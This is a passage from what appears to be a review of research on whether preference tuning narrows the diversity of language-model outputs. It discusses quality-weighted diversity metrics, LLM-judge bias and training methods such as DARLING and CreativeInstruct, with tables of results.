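where q₁ and q₂ are the two quality ratings. Two base stories with a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2 score 0.07. Two tuned stories with a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.6 score 0.26, even though they are much more alike. Because the formula multiplies the two quality ratings, doubling the quality of every story makes up for a 75% fall in dissimilarity.

Preference-tuned models scored 1.53 standard deviations higher than base models on this combined measure but 4.58 lower on dissimilarity alone. The finding that tuned stories have more "effective" diversity therefore depends on how the formula weighs quality against variety, and a different scale for the quality ratings would change that weighting. Shypula and colleagues report a comparison of good outputs alone for code but not for stories, so their results can't show whether the good stories became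 more alike.

### Scoring originality and quality together

The metrics above measure variety across samples. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, a version of the paper cited earlier as *Measuring LLM Novelty*, instead scored single outputs. Originality is the share of an output's n-grams that don't occur in the model's training data. Quality is a rating by GPT-4o, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The novelty score is the harmonic mean of the two:

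novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality).

An output with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of only 0.18. With the harmonic mean, neither original gibberish nor a perfect copy of a famous poem can score well.

The researchers compared OLMo-7B with its tuned version on 250 prompts for each of three tasks. These are the results for 5-grams.

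| Task | Quality: base | Quality: tuned | Originality: base | Originality: tuned | Novelty: base | Novelty: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a story | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Writing a line of poetry | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Solving a problem with everyday objects | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Originality and quality both rose here, so the combined score was not hiding a loss of originality behind a gain in quality. This challenges the usual finding more strongly than the result from Shypula and colleagues, whose tuned models wrote more repetitive programs once invalid ones were excluded.

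The comparison still covers only one pair of models. The base model also saw five examples in its prompt, which could have made its wording more like theirs. Each model wrote one output per prompt, so the scores don't measure variety across runs. And as the critics of n-gram novelty point out, new phrases don't necessarily express new ideas.

### Who decides what counts as good?

A quality threshold can favour conventional work. GPT-4o rated story endings on how well they developed the characters already introduced, and on coherence, logical progression and grammar. A good surreal ending could lose points on most of these. Its ratings correlated with people's at .53 to .62 on the three tasks, but people can have the same bias. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that non-expert readers may highly rate text that a model has memorised, because they don't recognise it.

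If a judge marks down unusual answers, filtering by quality removes them from the base model's outputs before anyone measures variety. Tuning then seems to have removed only bad answers, because the judge counted the original ones as bad. Results for mathematics and code help avoid this problem because a program can check whether an answer is correct without marking it down for being unusual. Among answers that passed such a check, variety usually still fell after tuning.

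Researchers who study stories could reduce the problem by asking people only whether each story makes sense and fits the prompt, then measuring originality among the stories that pass. The conditional DAT's appropriateness gate works this way, but it uses embeddings instead of human judges.

Averages and low thresholds can also hide a loss of outstanding work. Suppose people rate a tuned model's answers 7 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a base model's answers 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If both sets of ratings are normally distributed, 98% of the tuned model's answers score above 6, compared with 16% of the base model's. But in 500 answers from each model, about three of the base model's would score above 9, and almost certainly none of the tuned model's would.

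The OLMo results partly answer whether real base models have this advantage. Among the top 10% of outputs, the tuned model's lead in novelty shrank from 0.07 to 0.01 for stories, from 0.34 to 0.11 for poetry and from 0.13 to 0.04 for problems with everyday objects. Much of the benefit of tuning therefore came from improving ordinary outputs. The base model's best outputs came close to the tuned model's but didn't exceed them, at least by a score that depends on GPT-4o's quality ratings.

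### Is the trade-off forced?

If good answers had to be similar, every method that restored variety would lower quality. Several recent training methods test this, although they all start from already-tuned models.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changed the reward in reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers, and a classifier groups those with the same meaning. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug", those two each have a diversity of 2/3, and the other two each have 1. The method, DARLING, multiplies this number by the ordinary quality reward, so the model gains little from repeating a good answer or from giving a bad one that is different.

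| Llama 3.1 8B | Wins on AlpacaEval (general requests) | Distinct answers of 10 on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| After training for quality alone | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| After DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Training for quality alone removed more than half of the distinct answers. DARLING kept them and still achieved a higher win rate, so that gain in quality didn't require losing them. The pattern was similar for a 70-billion-parameter model.

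The number of distinct answers may overstate the gain in ideas. Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier, so a model could learn what this kind of classifier counts as different. In one example, a user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says that no reasoning is needed. The starting model answers "Amazon" four times. The DARLING model names three shops in four answers, each with a long justification. The two answers that recommend the same shop give different reasons, and the researchers count them as meaningfully distinct. The user, who asked for no reasoning, might see them as the same answer with extra text.

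Preference tuning can also increase variety if developers choose the pairs with that aim. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande and colleagues paired stories with redrafts of matched length that were meant to avoid repetition. They marked the redraft as the preferred answer, and kept a pair only if the redraft scored higher on both quality and diversity. DPO on 3,000 such pairs made the models' answers more varied on four creative tasks, including the AUT and the DAT, while quality fell slightly or rose. So DPO's effect on variety depends partly on which answers it rewards.

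In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) tried to teach tuned models when to write like a base model. They generated text by switching between a base model and its tuned version, letting the base model choose words where many continuations were plausible. They then marked the base model's passages with special tags and trained the tuned model on the result, so it learned to insert the tags itself.

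The Vendi Score of the stories rose in all five models tested, from 2.9 to 4.7 in Llama 3.1 8B, for example. The paper describes the effect on quality as minimal, but the automatic ratings for relevance to the prompt and for coherence fell in all five models. On a five-point scale, relevance fell by an average of about half a point and coherence by about a quarter of a point. Ratings for fluency and general writing quality rose in some models and fell in others.

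Sahu and colleagues also had three raters compare sets of five stories from the original tuned Llama model and the retrained one, so that the raters could see repetition that single stories would hide. The raters judged the retrained model's set more creative in 70.3% of comparisons. Their agreement on quality was slightly worse than chance, so the researchers left quality out of the human results. The comparisons support a gain in creativity over the tuned model, but they can't show whether quality fell. The raters saw no stories from the base model, so the comparisons also can't show how much of its originality the retraining recovered.
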